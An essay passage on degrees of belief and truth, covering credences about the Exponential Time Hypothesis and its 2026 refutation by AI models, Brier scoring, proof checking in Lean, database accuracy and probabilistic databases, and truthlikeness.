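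Other experts disagreed with him, sometimes by a lot. Lance Fortnow objected in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a 20% probability for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". Some people had argued that P might equal NP because the field had produced surprises before. Fortnow replied that they had picked out the surprises and ignored the many theorems that went as expected, like someone who hopes to win a lottery because other people have won it. He added that there had been no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s.

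In a talk from about 2014, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams said that he believed the hypothesis was false and that this was a minority opinion. His title slide has "~ 1%" next to the name of the hypothesis, apparently as his probability that it is true. If so, he had become much less sure by 2018 that it was false. He also said that trying to refute it had given him ideas he would never have found otherwise, so his belief had been useful to him whether or not it was true.

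### The refutation

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had found a faster method. The number of steps is still 2 raised to some power, but the power is no longer a fixed multiple of *n*. It is at most a constant times

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

and the fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. However small a *c* the hypothesis allows, the power therefore falls below *cn* in the end. It falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.75 when *n* is 2⁶⁴, and it does not reach 0.02 until *n* is about 2 to the power of a million.

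The method works for rules of any fixed length, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the strong version is also false. The nondeterministic version is false too, because when no setting works, a record of the method's run proves it, and anyone can check the record in the same time as the run itself. Anthropic released its own paper soon after OpenAI's. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, then posted simpler proofs.

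OpenAI had described its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise others to understand them. For this result it approached Williams. According to Xu, Williams led the work of understanding, checking and releasing the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to help. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo said the first version they received was completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

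The result has no practical use as it stands. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), a number with 39,457 digits. Nobody could therefore have discovered that the hypothesis was false by timing this method on a computer.

The refutation also gives little evidence about whether P ≠ NP. Fortnow pointed out that it gives no new result even for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The many results that researchers had derived from the hypothesis have lost that support, but they may still be true. One of them is that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among *n* people takes exponential time. Someone who believed this only because of the hypothesis should now be less sure of it,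 but has no proof that it is false.

### Was 70% a mistake?

Anyone who said between 1999 and 2026 that 3-SAT needs exponential time said something false. As Carnap observed, "true" does not need a date, so the hypothesis was already false before October. "70% likely" could still have been a correct report of how well the evidence supported the hypothesis in 2018, depending on how good that evidence was.

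Gasarch had set out the usual reasons in a draft of about 2024, published unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had two reasons, besides his own opinion, for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had tried and failed to solve problems such as 3-SAT quickly, and a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true. He had only the failed attempts to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He called them "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting, and wished for a theorem like the one that supports P ≠ NP.

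Failure to find something is evidence that it does not exist, to the extent that people would probably have found it if it did. Suppose someone started at 50% and then learned only that nineteen years of searching, from 1999 to 2018, had produced no faster method. If there is no such method, the search was certain to fail. If there is one, call the probability that everybody would miss it *f*. The revised credence in the hypothesis is then

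0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1 / (1 + *f*)

which is 70% when *f* is about 43%. To reach 99% by this route, one would have to think that researchers had only a 1% probability of missing an existing method. The first assumption is plausible, since the searchers were good and the problem was hard. The second was too optimistic about what nineteen years of human effort can rule out. So 70% was defensible on this evidence, and near-certainty was not.

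Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, opposed avoiding the risk by refusing to have an opinion. He thought that "there can be such a thing as too much skepticism in science", and that computer scientists would not learn the truth about computation any faster by discarding all evidence short of proof. Levy's rule for belief in mathematics is the opposite, and the events of October count somewhat in its favour. Gasarch had four favourite conjectures of this kind. Anthropic's model refuted two by slightly improving long-standing methods, one for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and one for finding shortest routes through a network. The third, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was also false. The fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, and Gasarch gave his own record as "1-for-4".

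Such a record is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Fortnow noted in 2018 that a single algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, whereas showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. Claims of hardness are therefore likely to be settled sooner when they are false. All four of the claims listed as false in Williams's table could be refuted by finding an algorithm. OpenAI's models refuted L ≠ RL in the release of 6 October, which Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). P ≠ NP remained open, and proving it would require a proof about every algorithm. A single discovery refuted three of the four false claims, so the four are not separate tests of Williams's judgement.

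Seto, by contrast, wrote around 2019 that he believed the strong version was false, but admitted that he had no grounds for this. His belief was correct. Somebody who gave the ordinary hypothesis a 70% probability after weighing the evidence had reasoned better than somebody who gave it 5% on a hunch, even though the 5% was closer to the truth.

### Scoring a credence

The Brier score measures how far a credence is from the truth. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for scoring forecasts, and people now use it for beliefs of every kind. The score for a single claim is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth value, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Williams's 70% for a false claim scores 0.7², or 0.49. A colleague at 95% would have scored about 0.90. Williams averages 0.14 over the four refuted claims in the table, whereas someone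 who said 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

The truth value here is 1 or 0, as in the four-step argument about the die, but it is the target for credences, and other credences are permitted. De Finetti proved a theorem about this kind of score, and the philosopher James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), turned the idea into an argument that credences should obey the probability axioms. Joyce assumed only that people want their credences to be close to the truth, and his argument does not involve betting.

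Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its denial. They add up to 1.2, so they break the axioms. Compare them with 0.7 and 0.3, adding the squares for the claim and the denial:

| | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| The claim is false | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The second pair is closer to the truth in both cases. You can work this out without knowing whether the claim is true, so you have a reason to change your credences straight away.

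A graph shows why it always works, with the credence in the claim on one axis and the credence in its denial on the other. The ideal point is (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false. Coherent credences lie on the line between these two points. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings you closer to both ends. The nearest point to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.7, 0.3), and the squared distance between them is 0.02, which is the improvement in each row of the table. If a point is already on the line, moving it closer to one end takes it farther from the other.

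The argument depends on squaring the differences, or on some other measure with similar properties. If one adds the plain differences instead, the two pairs tie, at 0.6 if the claim is true and 1.4 if it is false. A good reason to avoid plain differences is that they encourage people to exaggerate. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%. With squares the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest answer has the lower one. Critics reply that this is a reason to score forecasters with squares, but not yet a reason to think that squares measure closeness to the truth.

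Conjectures raise a more serious problem. The theorem compares scores in every possible case, and tomorrow's weather has two. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false as a matter of logic and mathematics, so there was never a possible case in which it was true, and the table's row headed "the claim is true" must be removed. In the remaining row, a credence of 0 in the hypothesis and 1 in its denial scores 0, while Williams's 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.98. Taken strictly, the accuracy argument therefore implies that everybody should have rejected the hypothesis completely from the day it was proposed, when nobody had any way of knowing that it was false. Had it been true, everybody should have been completely confident in it. This is the same demand for logical omniscience as in the bookmaker's bet on a digit of pi.

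A possible repair is to use Hacking's personal possibilities and count every case that the person has not yet ruled out. Both rows then return, and the argument works as before. It even applies to half-finished mathematics. Suppose someone gives the strong version 40% and the ordinary version 30%. Before anyone had proved that the strong version implies the ordinary one, there were four cases, and no other pair of credences does better in all four. The proof removes the case in which the strong version is true and the ordinary one false. After that, giving each version 35% does better in all three remaining cases. The penalty is 0.845 instead of 0.85 if both are true, 0.545 instead of 0.65 if only the ordinary version is, and 0.245 instead of 0.25 if neither is.

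The repaired argument shows that incoherent credences are further from the truth in every case the person has not excluded, but no longer in every possible case. Like Hacking's axioms, it also gave nobody in 2018 a reason to prefer 30% to 70%, because that choice depended on the evidence.

### Whether a proof ends the uncertainty

By this standard a proof should settle the question, because it rules out every case but one, but David Hume denied that it does so for human beings. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he granted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but pointed out that people make mistakes in applying them, so that "all knowledge degenerates into probability." He thought that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof at first, and that confidence grows each time the author rechecks the steps, then with the approval of friends, and finally with the approval of scholars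 generally.

Hume went on to argue that my estimate of my own reliability is also fallible, as is my estimate of that estimate. He wrongly concluded that each new doubt must lower the probability until nothing remained. Doubts about an estimate can raise it or lower it. If I am 99% sure of a proof, and then consider that my reliability is equally likely to be 98% or 100%, the average is still 99%. But the history of mathematics supports his first point.

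In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. He knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and he planned to set that country aside, colour the rest, and then free a colour for it. For a country with four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, Kempe considered the chain of connected red and green countries starting at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping the two colours along it frees red. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so one can swap blue and yellow on one side of the chain instead.

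This is correct, but for a country with five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two such swaps at once. Either swap works alone, but the first can break the chain of countries that the second depends on. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which it fails.

Yet the theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. A mathematician who trusted Kempe's argument in 1885 and gave the theorem 99% gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001, even though the argument doesn't work. As with Seto's hunch, the score measures only how far the probability was from the truth.

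Journals still publish faulty proofs. In 2025, one published an article claiming to prove that SAT, the general form of the puzzle with rules of any length, requires exponential time. Allender and Williams wrote in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the article "falls far short of a proof" because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods. Even careful experts cannot check everything they rely on. Fortnow said in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise, but that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusts their authors and other readers.

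OpenAI published its refutation together with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author has to spell out every step, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. The program would not have accepted Kempe's double swap without a proof that the swaps do not interfere. Fortnow gives a smaller example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A well-known argument about random algorithms uses an inequality that fails for very short inputs. People ignore this on paper, but in Lean the author has to handle the short inputs separately.

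Such a check reverses the order in which Hume thought confidence grows. Aaronson (2026) reported in an earlier post on the same blog, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had passed Lean before any human understood it. Henry Yuen, who had worked on another problem that OpenAI's model solved, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the model's proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, though he would need time to digest it. By contrast, OpenAI had to retract one result in its October release, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

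Hume said that merchants arrange their accounts so that mistakes show up, rather than relying on the certainty of arithmetic or only on the skill of their accountants. A proof checker does this for a whole proof, and a reader can run it without trusting the author, which was Easwaran's reason for preferring proofs to Rabin's test. The reader still has to trust the checking program and the computer, but those have checked a great many other proofs, and an error in them would be very unlikely to affect both this result and the simpler proofs that people have written since. Anyone who knows this should give the Exponential Time Hypothesis a credence so close to 0 that the difference will never matter.

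Lean cannot check whether the formal statement it has verified means what people take it to mean. If an author defined 3-SAT or stated the time limit incorrectly, Lean might correctly verify a proof of something else, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the claim. Szeider did so the day after OpenAI's announcement and found that the statement was correct, although its time limit, while still low enough to refute the hypothesis, is slightly weaker than the paper's.

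## A database record: what the table says and whether it is so

Users of a database, like readers of a computer-checked proof, have to compare what is written down with the claim they care about. Suppose a bank's customer table has a row for Ana with the address 12 Mill Road. There are two claims to consider:

1. The table contains "12 Mill Road" as Ana's address.
2. Ana lives at 12 Mill Road.

A clerk can settle the first by looking up the row. The clerk may mistype the customer number, or the screen may show an old copy of the table, but a second lookup usually exposes such faults. (Asking a language model is riskier: when Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *ClaimDB*, had 30 models check claims against large databases, more than half scored below 55%.)

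Both claims are fixed, so the argument about the die would give each a probability of 1 or 0. The clerk has looked at the row, so their credence in the first claim should now be close to 1. The row is evidence for the second claim but doesn't settle it, like a witness's report about a coin. Someone may have typed 12 instead of 21 when Ana opened the account, she may have moved, or someone may have merged her file with that of another customer with the same name.

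Of these errors, only an outdated address becomes more likely with time. Suppose the bank's staff enter 1 address in 100 wrongly and attach 1 in 200 to the wrong customer, and 8% of customers move each year without telling the bank. If these errors are independent, a new address has a 98.5% probability of being correct. After five years without an update, the probability is about 65%.

### How often records are wrong

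People measure a database's accuracy by checking a sample of its records. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a method in which an expert gives each record a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't, and the accuracy is the average of these scores. An accuracy of 94% is therefore the share of records that are correct, and no single record is 94% correct.

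Researchers recently took this approach with a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Ana, works in, Lisbon). They had extracted its 38 million triples from a language model. According to *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), people compared 200 of the triples with evidence from the web and found 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest in between. With a sample that size, a 95% confidence interval for the share of true triples is about 90% to 97%. When the judge saw triples without a description of their subject, the share judged true fell to 80%, because a name alone often doesn't show which person or place a triple is about. Mistakes also occurred while building the base, in deciding whether two mentions referred to the same thing. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that 94.5% of the decisions to treat two mentions as the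 same were correct, as were 97.5% of the decisions to keep them apart.

A database's overall accuracy rate can be a poor guide to whether one record is right. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes an audit of obscure entries in Wikidata, the public knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. About 95% of the founding years were right but only 25% of the headquarters, many of which were out of date, since companies can move. For sculptures, about 70% of the creators were right, and the wrong entries often named the foundry that had cast the bronze. These percentages are rough because the audit made only about 120 checks on the web, but the 25% is still a better guide to an obscure company's listed headquarters than an average over all kinds of fact.

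Reporters who checked a sample of Wikipedia pages also separated outdated information from information that was wrong from the start. According to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, they used AI to flag suspicious passages and counted an error only if two people were convinced of it. At least 20% of the pages had outdated information, and almost as many had information that had never been correct. Each page may contain hundreds of facts, so the share of single facts that are outdated or wrong must be far lower.

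Official registers have similar problems. Nigeria's electoral commission announced in December 2026 that it was removing about 2.4 million duplicate and invalid entries, or 2.3%, from a register of about 103 million (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). That figure covers only the errors the commission found. Both entries in a duplicate pair may have the right name and date of birth, and the mistake is to count them as two voters. Duplicates violate the assumption that things with different names are different things, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter listed among the assumptions behind databases in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981).

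Sometimes officials know that a register is wrong without knowing which entries are wrong. Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission, could describe the number of duplicate or redundant entries only as "undefined, but potentially significant" in its *First Report on Ireland's Electoral Registers Calls for Accuracy Audits* (2025). Comparing the number of registered voters with the population can reveal a surplus, as in The Echo's *More people have votes in Cork than live in the county*, but identifying the surplus names requires other evidence. The Irish Times' *Council staff check radio death notices and RIP.ie* (2025) reports that some council staff listen to death notices on the radio. Councils removed some 300,000 names in two years, according to The Journal's *Some 300,000 names removed from electoral register in the last two years*.

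Software can search a large database for entries that make no sense, which takes less work than checking whether they are true. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search of about 600,000 triples from DBpedia, a knowledge base that draws on Wikipedia. One triple gave Baghdad as the occupation of a man called Ibn al-Tilmidh. For the thousand most important subjects, an average of 14% of triples had a contradiction of this kind. But a triple with the wrong city as his birthplace would pass the test. The test also rejects some true triples, such as one that places the Parker Dam on the Colorado River, because DBpedia doesn't classify dams as the kind of thing that the relation requires.

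### When the record makes the fact

An electoral register describes voters and also helps determine who can vote. The Electoral Commission's *Report on the accuracy and completeness of the electoral registers*, a study of the United Kingdom's registers for 2022, concluded that around 14% of eligible people would be unable to vote if an election were called, because they were missing from the registers or incorrectly registered. The register has no effect on whether Ben is old enough to vote, but it affects whether he can vote on Thursday.

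In England and Wales, entering someone in the land register as the owner of a house gives that person the legal title, even if the transfer was forged. A court can order a correction, but the person named remains the legal owner until the entry is changed. "The register names Ben as the owner" and "Ben is the legal owner" are still different claims, but under this law the first makes the second true.

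A bank's ledger determines the balance of an account, but what the bank owes the customer depends on the payments people actually made. If a clerk credits £5,000 to Ana's account by mistake, her balance goes up by £5,000, and a shop's card machine, which checks the balance, will accept her card. The bank doesn't owe her the money, though, and can normally take it back.

These cases come closest to justifying the objection to "83%". Once you have read the land register correctly, you can be almost certain who the legal owner is, because the register cannot be wrong about this in the way that the bank can be wrong about where Ana lives. A buyer who hasn't seen the register is like the players around the cup, and may reasonably be 95% sure that the seller owns the house. Even after reading the entry, you may not know whether the transfer was forged or whether a court will correct the entry.

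### What the table leaves out

In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), Reiter also studied what people may conclude when a table does not contain something. He gave the example of an airline database with no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse. A user concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This relies on what Reiter called the closed-world assumption, under which any claim that does not follow from the database is false. Under the open-world assumption, such a claim may be true or false.

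He compared the two on a small table of teachers and students. The table has a row for each student that a teacher is known to teach, and two of the four teachers have a row with student B. If a user asks who does *not* teach B, a closed-world system returns the other two teachers. An open-world system returns nobody, since a missing row doesn't prove that a teacher does not teach B. Reiter pointed out that the first answer presumes "total knowledge about the domain", and thought this reasonable in most applications. Imielinski (1999), reviewing *On Closed World Data Bases*, credits him with observing that queries in SQL, the standard database query language, make the same assumption.

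The closed-world assumption is safe for an airline's own timetable, which partly decides what flights exist. It is not safe for an electoral register, because people who are eligible to vote may be missing from it. The assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database contains only the claim "Ana or Ben works in Lisbon". It doesn't follow that Ana works there, or that Ben does, so the assumption makes both of those claims false. But then neither works in Lisbon, which contradicts the database. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, including those that list only simple facts.

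The closed-world assumption gives a missing fact a probability of 0, and the open-world assumption gives it no particular probability. People often know enough to do better than either. Suppose half of a firm's employees work in Lisbon, and the Lisbon staff list includes 98% of those employees and nobody else. Ana is not on the list. Of every 100 employees, 50 work elsewhere and 1 works in Lisbon but is missing from the list, so the probability that Ana works in Lisbon is 1/51, or about 2%. Her absence from the list is evidence for the same reason that a failed search for a faster algorithm was evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

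A row may also have a blank in one column, which database designers call a null. Ireland's electoral registers have a postcode for only 69.8% of entries, according to The Echo. In 2013, Freebase, then the largest open knowledge base, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, *Knowledge Vault*, 2014). All of those people were born somewhere, so the null means only that the database lacks the answer. A null for date of death is ambiguous, because the person may be alive or may have died on a date that nobody entered.

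SQL treats a comparison with a null, meaning a blank value, as "unknown", and a search returns only the rows for which the condition is true. If Ana's city is blank, she won't appear in a search for customers in Leeds or in a search for customers outside Leeds. She won't even appear in a search for customers who are in Leeds or not in Leeds, although that description fits everyone. "Unknown" describes a gap in the table, not a third truth value for the claim that Ana lives in Leeds.

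### Possible worlds

An ordinary table either has a row or doesn't, and it doesn't record how sure anyone was. *Quality of Descriptive Information on Cultural Heritage Objects* (2026) reports that specialists listed "unmarked uncertainties" among the problems in records of museum objects. A probabilistic database deals with this by storing a probability with each row. Dan Suciu, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, developed much of the theory with colleagues.

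Suppose a table has two uncertain rows. "Ana works in Lisbon" has a probability of 0.8, and "Ben works in Lisbon" has a probability of 0.5. Each row may belong in the correct table or not, so there are four tables that might be the correct one. Researchers call these possible worlds. If the rows are independent, the weight of each world is the product of the probabilities of what holds in it:

| Who works in Lisbon | Weight | Does anyone work in Lisbon? |
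|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | Yes |
| Only Ana | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | Yes |
| Only Ben | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | No |

Suciu and a colleague give the general rule in *Probabilistic Databases with MarkoViews* (2012). If *p*(*t*) is the probability of row *t*, the weight of a world *I* is

P(*I*) = ∏ *p*(*t*) for the rows in *I* × ∏ (1 − *p*(*t*)) for the rows not in *I*

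*On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) explains that the system answers a question by adding the weights of the worlds in which the answer is yes. Here the total is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. Each world is an ordinary database with a definite answer, never "90% yes". One of the four worlds matches the facts, and the 0.9 arises because the user doesn't know which one.

The first two steps of the argument about the die therefore hold in every world, while the probability is spread across the worlds. If you learn that Ana does not work in Lisbon, you cross out the first two rows of the table. The remaining two rows each have weight 0.1, so the probability that someone works in Lisbon drops to 0.5.

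Listing all the worlds soon becomes impossible, because a thousand uncertain rows have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. This question can be answered without the list, by multiplying the probabilities that each person is elsewhere and subtracting the result from 1. No such shortcut is known for some other questions, such as whether any supplier under investigation has delivered a faulty part, when the investigations, deliveries and faults are all uncertain. Nilesh Dalvi and Suciu proved that every question in a large class is either quick to answer or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a puzzle like 3-SAT.

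### When the rows are not independent

The two probabilities for Ana and Ben do not determine the four weights. *Consistency Checking and Querying in Probabilistic Databases under Integrity Constraints* (2013) treats independence as only one of the ways to assign weights that fit the same rows. Suppose Ben is Ana's assistant and works in Lisbon only if she does. Or suppose the firm always keeps at least one of them there:

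| | Independent | Ben only if Ana | Always at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Only Ana | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only Ben | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Anyone in Lisbon | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

Ana's probability is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5 in every column, but the answer to the question varies.

The error can be much larger with more rows. Suppose ten names come from one staff list, which has an 80% probability of being current. If the list is current, all ten people work in Lisbon. If it isn't, the whole office has moved and none of them does. The probability that all ten work there is therefore 80%, and the probability that none does is 20%. A system that gave each person an 80% probability and assumed independence would put these figures at about 11% and one in 10 million.

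Conflicting values for the same fact need different treatment. Suppose Ana has only one home, and her address is 12 Mill Road with probability 0.6 and 7 Park Street with probability 0.3. If the two rows were independent, she would live at both with probability 0.18. *Consensus Answers for Queries over Probabilistic Databases* (2008) describes one solution, which is to group the addresses as alternatives, of which at most one can be correct. The remaining 0.1 is then the probability that she lives somewhere else.

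*Conditioning Probabilistic Databases* (2008) offers another solution, illustrated by a rule that each social security number belongs to only one name. The system starts with independent rows, deletes every world that breaks the rule and scales up the remaining weights to total 1. For Ana's addresses, this gives about 51% for Mill Road, 15% for Park Street and 34% for neither. The two methods give different results because the 0.6 is taken to allow for the rival address already in the first but not in the second, so choosing between them requires knowing where the 0.6 came from.

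### Google's Knowledge Vault

In 2014 researchers at Google described Knowledge Vault, a probabilistic database of 1.6 billion triples whose probabilities came from software. Of these triples, 271 million had a probability of at least 0.9, and about a third of those were not in Freebase.

The system's programs extracted triples from the text, layout, tables and annotations of web pages. For each triple, the system combined the number of websites where each program had found it with the program's average score. It also estimated how plausible the triple was from facts already in Freebase. The combined score from the extraction programs was only 0.14 for the claim that the ice hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, and adding that information raised the probability to 0.61. The 0.14 was based on statements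 from two web pages. One said that he had accepted a scholarship to the university and played there for four years, so a person who read it would have been far more confident. The score was low because the programs could extract so little from the two pages.

Dong and colleagues then adjusted the scores so that they would be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the triples with a probability of 0.9 would be true. They reported that the final probabilities were calibrated. But they had too many triples to check by hand, so they decided which were true by a rule they called the local closed-world assumption. A triple counted as true if it was in Freebase, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and relation. If Freebase had no value, they left the triple out. Freebase often listed only about five actors for a film, so this rule would count a triple naming a sixth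 actor as false even if it was correct.

Dong and colleagues therefore asked people to judge a sample of triples covering ten relations, and discarded 305 that the judges could not settle. The probability that the system ranked a randomly chosen true triple above a randomly chosen false one was 0.959 with the labels from Freebase and 0.869 with those from people. They considered the drop small enough to justify their rule. This comparison shows only that the system was still fairly good at ranking true triples above false ones. It doesn't show that 90% of the triples at 0.9 were true by human judgement, because halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged.

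Even if the probabilities were right, they were too low for some purposes. According to Dong's slides *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2014), Google required 99% accuracy for the knowledge base behind its search results. Among 271 million triples, 2.7 million would be false at an error rate of 1%, and 27 million at a rate of 10%.

Knowledge Vault also treated its triples as independent. The researchers tried making the probabilities of a person's possible birthplaces add up to 1, but this worked badly because Honolulu and Hawaii are both correct for Barack Obama. The system could not yet handle facts that stop being true. Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and Larry Page was in 2014, so whether an undated triple naming either man is true depends on the year.

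### Confidence scores in recent research

Researchers now use the term "uncertain knowledge graph" for a set of triples with confidence scores. *Scalable Uncertainty Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, a thesis plan by Wu (2026), points out that the usual standards for storing and querying triples still assume that each is either true or false. In one of its examples, a grinding machine has a 12% probability of an overheating fault, based on experts' observations. In a later example, the database has no information about faults in the same machine, so Wu derives a 12% probability of a fault from a statistic about angle grinders in general. Anyone who then inspected the machine and found it working normally should drop the second figure, because it describes a wider class than the one the machine now belongs to.

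Other researchers train programs to predict missing confidence scores. *Spectral Initialization and Scheduled Graph Smoothness for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Completion* (Jahin, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) reports an average squared error of 0.009 on triples that an earlier system had extracted from web pages. This error is measured against the confidence that the earlier system assigned, not against the truth value, so it is not a Brier score. If the earlier system gave a false triple 0.9, a program that also predicts 0.9 has an error of 0 but a Brier score of 0.81. The method may be very good at reproducing the scores, but this result cannot show whether they are calibrated. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) criticizes work in this field for concentrating on representing uncertainty and lacking an effective way to measure it.

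Papers don't agree on what the number measures. *Fuzzy, Neutrosophic, and Uncertain Graph Theory* (2026) attaches a value between 0 and 1 to each triple and lets readers call it a "fuzzy truth degree" or a "confidence degree". For the grinding machine, a confidence of 0.12 would mean that it probably has no fault, while a truth degree of 0.12 would mean that it is overheating slightly, and someone could be quite certain of that. Wu considers only probabilities, arguing that degrees of truth do not combine in the way statistical inference requires.

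## Newton's gravity and a borderline bald man: truth that seems to come in degrees

Some claims seem partly true even when nobody is uncertain about the facts. A teacher who knows pi to ten decimal places may still tell a class that it is 3.14, and a barber may hesitate to call Tom bald despite seeing every hair on his head. If such claims really are partly true, the argument about the die fails at its second step, which gives every claim a truth value of 1 or 0.

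Rounding is the easier case, because a claim that states its tolerance is either true or false rather than partly true. As an equation, "pi is 3.14" is false, because pi is 3.14159... The difference is about 0.0016, so "pi is within 0.002 of 3.14" is true and "pi is within 0.001 of 3.14" is false. Measurements work the same way. "The stone weighs 50 grams, give or take 2" is either true or false, and someone who has weighed the stone once may also think it 95% likely.

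### Rough descriptions

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, gave an example that is harder to restate. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) he asked whether it is true that France is hexagonal. He thought the description might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and concluded that it is rough, and neither true nor false. Somebody could draw a hexagon on a map and claim that the whole French border is within 100 kilometres of it. That claim is true or false, but it isn't what the general meant, because the general had no particular hexagon or distance in mind.

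Teller (2016), in *Modeling Truth*, shows how one might still call such descriptions true. Suppose someone measures John with a sewing tape and reports that he is 180 cm tall. Nobody is exactly 180 cm tall, so the report is false if it means "exactly". But it may also mean that John's height is close enough to 180 cm for people's purposes, and then it can be true. Teller compares the two readings to two maps. The first has sharp lines and wrongly shows two equal distances as slightly different. The second is so blurred that the difference can't be seen.

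On this account nobody can replace "as makes no difference" with a number of millimetres, because people's purposes are not that definite. If you want chocolate ice cream, some things would clearly satisfy you, some clearly wouldn't, and you would be unsure about others. Teller denies that this makes truth subjective. People set the standard, but they don't decide whether John's height meets it.

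Teller also thinks that, outside some parts of mathematics, no statement is both completely precise and completely accurate. Even "John's height is between one and three metres" assumes that John has a single height, although people's heights vary by about a centimetre over a day and depend on posture and hair. David Braun and Theodore Sider had argued from similar premises that sentences are rarely, if ever, true or false, and that people harmlessly ignore this. Teller treats the same considerations as a reason to change the theory of truth, since people plainly do say true things about heights.

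Newton's law of gravity raises a different problem, because its error depends on where one applies it. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, general relativity corrects it by roughly one part in 100 million. For starlight that grazes the Sun, the Newtonian calculation gives only half the bending that astronomers observe. A physicist can state a tolerance for each case, but only with better observations or a better theory. Nobody can yet do this for general relativity itself, which physicists expect to fail where quantum effects become important. The claim restated with tolerances also covers only the accuracy of certain calculations. It leaves out the force in Newton's theory that acts instantly across empty space, and general relativity has no such force.

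Approximate theories have often replaced other approximate theories. In *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto points out that Newton's theory agreed only approximately with the laws of Galileo and Kepler that it explained. Karl Popper wanted to be able to call such changes progress even if every theory in the series is false. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) quotes him as writing that people may have reason to conjecture that Einstein's theory of gravity is false but "a better approximation to truth than Newton's."

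### Popper's definition

Truthlikeness, the usual name for what Popper was trying to define, is how close a claim, even a false one, comes to the whole truth about some subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) introduces it with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "There are nine planets" is false, but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion". Among true claims, "there are between seven and nine" comes closer to the whole truth than "there are zero or more".

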